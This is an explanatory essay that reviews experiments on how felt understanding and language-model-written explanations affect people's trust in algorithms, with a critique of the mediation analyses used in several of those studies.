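| Very difficult | 3.76 | 3.29 | 3.99 | 3.08 |

Thinking the task was easy raised felt understanding of the judge by almost a point but made no difference for the algorithm. In an experiment by Bonezzi and colleagues, another 400 people rated how well they understood how a radiologist or an algorithm reads scans. Those who first wrote about how they differ from a radiologist rated their understanding of the radiologist at 3.25, compared with 4.17 in a control group. Writing about how they differ from an algorithm had no significant effect. This experiment is better evidence that similarity matters than Jones and Haga's court experiment, because it changed how similar people felt to the radiologist or algorithm instead of only measuring felt similarity.

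After people had explained the process, all four groups in the table gave nearly the same rating. This may not mean that they understood judges no better than algorithms, because the instructions probably pushed the ratings down. People had to write "GAP" wherever they couldn't explain something, and then read that they might have changed their mind about how deeply they understood. After that, most people may give a rating near 3, whatever they know. Cadario and colleagues used different instructions and found that a difference in ratings remained.

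Using one's own reasoning as a guide to a judge's also makes some sense. Someone who would hesitate to release a prisoner with a long record of violence is probably right that a judge would too.

### How mediation works

In another experiment by Bonezzi and colleagues, 300 people rated how well they understood the way a recruiter or an algorithm evaluates video interviews. They then imagined that the recruiter or algorithm had rejected them for a job and rated how much they would trust the decision.

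| Who evaluated the interview | Felt understanding (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | 5.61 | 4.05 |
| Recruiter, after people wrote about how they differ from one | 4.58 | 3.63 |
| Algorithm | 4.09 | 2.88 |

People trusted the algorithm less than the recruiter and felt they understood it less. A mediation analysis estimates how much of the difference in trust is explained by felt understanding. It multiplies the difference in felt understanding (1.52 points lower for the algorithm) by the additional trust associated with each extra point of felt understanding among people who read about the same decision-maker (0.29 points).

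1.52 × 0.29 = 0.44

This product is called the indirect effect. The total difference in trust was 1.18 points, so felt understanding doesn't account for the remaining 0.74 points. Those may reflect other reasons for distrust, such as doubt that an algorithm can judge character or resentment at being rejected by a machine. Even if felt understanding does cause trust, making the algorithm seem as understandable as the recruiter would close only a little over a third of the gap.

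### Text beside AI visualisations

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* used a mediation analysis and attributed nearly all of a gain in trust to felt understanding. The 128 online participants saw a whole set of seven AI visualisations, such as a Shapley chart of one patient's risk of dying and a heatmap of a faulty circuit board, once without explanatory text and once with explanations by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model. Half saw the versions with text first. Each time, participants rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that they understood how the visualised model works and trusted its prediction.

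The text raised average felt understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 (*d* = 0.47) and trust from 3.76 to 4.01 (*d* = 0.39). It didn't work for everyone, as about a quarter of the participants felt they understood less with the text. Each extra point gained in felt understanding went with 0.682 points more trust, so the indirect effect was:

0.351 × 0.682 = 0.239

The total gain in trust was 0.255 points, which leaves almost nothing for other routes.

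Nobody tested the participants' understanding, so the text may have taught them something or only made the models seem clear. It may also have raised trust because it was good publicity. The instructions to GPT-5.6 Sol asked it to finish by describing how the visualisation helps real users. For the circuit board, it added that heatmaps had helped inspectors find 93% of defects instead of 82%. Leaving out the three visualisations whose texts mentioned performance made little difference, as trust still rose by 0.22 points, but the other four texts followed the same template.

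### Same numbers, different causes

The first number in the multiplication, 0.351, comes from an experiment that varied whether people saw the text. The second, 0.682, shows only that people who gained more felt understanding also gained more trust, because the experimenters didn't raise felt understanding separately from everything else the text might do. Three invented users illustrate the problem.

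| | Rise in felt understanding | Rise in trust |
|---|---|---|
| First user | 0 | 0 |
| Second user | 1 | 0.5 |
| Third user | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 0.5 |

Each extra point of felt understanding is associated with an extra half point of trust. The indirect effect is therefore 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, which equals the entire gain in trust. The text appears to have increased trust by making users feel they understood the model.

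The table would be exactly the same if well-written text gave people a good impression of the model, and this impression raised both ratings. The text would have had no effect on the first user's impression and a strong effect on the third's. In that case, a designer who raised felt understanding in another way would not increase trust. The causation could also run from trust to felt understanding. Each extra point of trust goes with two points of felt understanding, so the same method gives 0.5 × 2 = 1, and trust appears to explain the entire gain in felt understanding.

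A shared impression is quite plausible in the real study, where people rated felt understanding and trust on the same page, with one statement for each. The researchers acknowledge that their analysis does not by itself establish a causal mechanism. An experimenter could get better evidence by randomly choosing half of the readers to explain the model in their own words after reading the text. If this lowered their felt understanding by half a point, and the estimated link is causal, their trust should fall by about a third of a point (0.5 × 0.68 = 0.34). Even this wouldn't be conclusive, because trying to explain a model might also make people notice its faults.

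The evidence that text raises trust also depends on people having seen the visualisations both with and without text, which real users rarely do. In the first half of the real experiment, when each person had seen only one version, those with text felt they understood more, by 0.35 points, but their trust was only 0.10 points higher (*p* = 0.40). The mediation figures would predict a difference in trust of about 0.24 points. The margin of error for that difference runs from 0.13 points lower with text to 0.32 points higher, so the result is consistent with both the prediction and no effect.

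### Forecasts from corrupted data

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested similar text on tasks with right and wrong answers. A model forecast a French household's weekly electricity consumption, and two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, turned the Shapley values for each forecast into a short explanation. The same two language models then served as judges in place of human readers.

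In one test, Lukassen and colleagues corrupted the past consumption figures behind 60 forecasts, making them too low in cold weeks and too high in warm ones. The Shapley values and the text based on them still correctly described how the model had used these false figures. The judges had to decide whether each forecast was reliable.

| Forecasts that the judges called unreliable | Without text | With text |
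|---|---|---|
| Corrupted data | 30% | 15% |
| Normal data | 5% | 2% |

The text halved the share of bad forecasts that the judges caught (*p* < 0.001). Lukassen and colleagues call this false reassurance, and suggest that the text made odd figures sound sensible. But the judges also raised fewer false alarms about normal forecasts. A standard measure of sensitivity, which compares the two rates in each column on a bell curve, was 1.12 without text and 1.09 with it. In Fleming and Lau's terms, the text seems to have changed the judges' bias, not their sensitivity. It may have made them less suspicious of all forecasts without making them worse at telling good ones from bad. That is still harmful if missing a bad forecast is worse than checking a good one.

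In the other four tests, text did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. One of these tests included explanations written for a different week's forecast. The judges' average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 without text, 3.95 with the right text and 3.90 with the wrong text. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of text raises confidence. This is plausible, but the differences are all small, and the increase with the wrong text was only borderline significant (*p* = 0.051).

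The judges were all language models, which were a poor substitute for people in Hong and Roth's experiment and may be here too. A person who pays heating bills might notice at once that a household seems to have used hardly any electricity in January, or might skip the figures and read only the text. Lukassen and colleagues think the problem could be worse with people, but they haven't tested this.

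### Adoption of good and bad systems

A patient who refuses an algorithm because she can't see how it works is worse off if it detects melanomas better than her doctor does. In *For Patients to Trust Medical AI, They Need to Understand It*, published in Harvard Business Review, the researchers who ran the skin cancer experiments present their findings as a way to overcome this resistance.

In three experiments by Bonezzi and colleagues, with about 200 people each, participants also demanded more transparency from an algorithm than from a human in the same role. The difference was largest for recruiting, at 5.66 compared with 4.73 out of 7. If people don't actually understand recruiters any better than algorithms, this is a double standard. One could then defend a diagram that makes a patient overestimate her understanding of an algorithm, because it only cancels the doctor's undeserved advantage.

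However, the diagram would presumably make people just as willing to use a bad algorithm. Suppose two apps both compare moles with a library, but one detects 95 of every 100 melanomas and the other detects 60. The same diagram describes both accurately, so the patient needs the detection rates to tell them apart. Young makes a similar point about human experts. Becoming a judge takes many years of competition, which gives people a reason to trust judges without seeing how they reason, and a solid track record could give people a reason to trust an algorithm in the same way.

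Written explanations can also increase trust in individual wrong answers, as they did in Palod and colleagues' experiment with exam problems. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people without medical training to decide whether moles in photographs were melanomas or harmless. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without help from an AI that was right about ten of them. Some saw only the AI's prediction and confidence level, while others also read an explanation written by a language model.

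| Change in accuracy with the AI's help | Prediction only | With written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | +8.6 points | +13.4 points |
| When the AI was wrong | −14.6 points | −21.1 points |

Adding an explanation to the AI's prediction raised people's accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. If these figures held for other systems, explanations would improve people's overall accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time (6.5 ÷ (4.8 + 6.5)). This AI was right 83% of the time, so people did better with explanations. But accuracy counts a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equal mistakes, even though a missed melanoma is worse for the patient.

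The AI called one harmless mole a melanoma, and the explanation cited the mole's asymmetry, border and colour. Cadario and colleagues had used the same criteria in a diagram that made people more willing to rely on an algorithm. The criteria are sound, but someone without training can't easily tell when a language model has misapplied them.

Expertise may help. Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians, who resisted the AI's mistakes and did best with its prediction alone, according to MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. However, the physicians had a harder task, naming skin conditions from photographs, so the two groups aren't directly comparable.

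People with some training can still trust AI too much, though. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, had 257 Chinese medical students choose medicines with advice from GPT-4o, which was right 73% of the time. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. Students who saw explanations changed their minds as much as 88% accurate advice would justify when the advice was right, and as much as 79% accurate advice would justify when it was wrong. Both figures are above the AI's actual accuracy, so the students trusted it too much, but explanations still raised their accuracy by about 3 points overall. Khanna and colleagues suggest showing explanations selectively, for instance only when the AI is very confident.

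Neither study measured felt understanding, so they show that explanations make people rely on AI more but not that felt understanding is the reason. Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak connect felt understanding to reliance more directly in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*. They found that people felt they understood an algorithm better if they believed they could get an explanation, even if they never read it, and that this feeling could lead to unfounded reliance. Sloman and Rabb's theory that people count knowledge they can access as their own would also predict this, but Ostinelli and colleagues attribute the effect to a feeling of empowerment. Either way, a company might win customers' trust in a bad algorithm by adding a link to an explanation, even if hardly anyone opens it.

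Better understanding doesn't always lead to more trust or better decisions. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) reports that people who could see the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its output but did not follow its predictions more closely. They were also worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Heatmaps lowered trust in the sentiment classifier that added up word scores, and users who trusted it more were worse at predicting its output.

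An experimenter could test whether an explanation helps people choose by offering them either a good app or a bad one, with or without the explanation. Suppose that without it, 40% of people adopt the good app and 30% adopt the bad one, and that with it, 60% adopt the good app and 50% adopt the bad one. The explanation would have raised adoption of both apps by 20 percentage points without making people any better at telling them apart.
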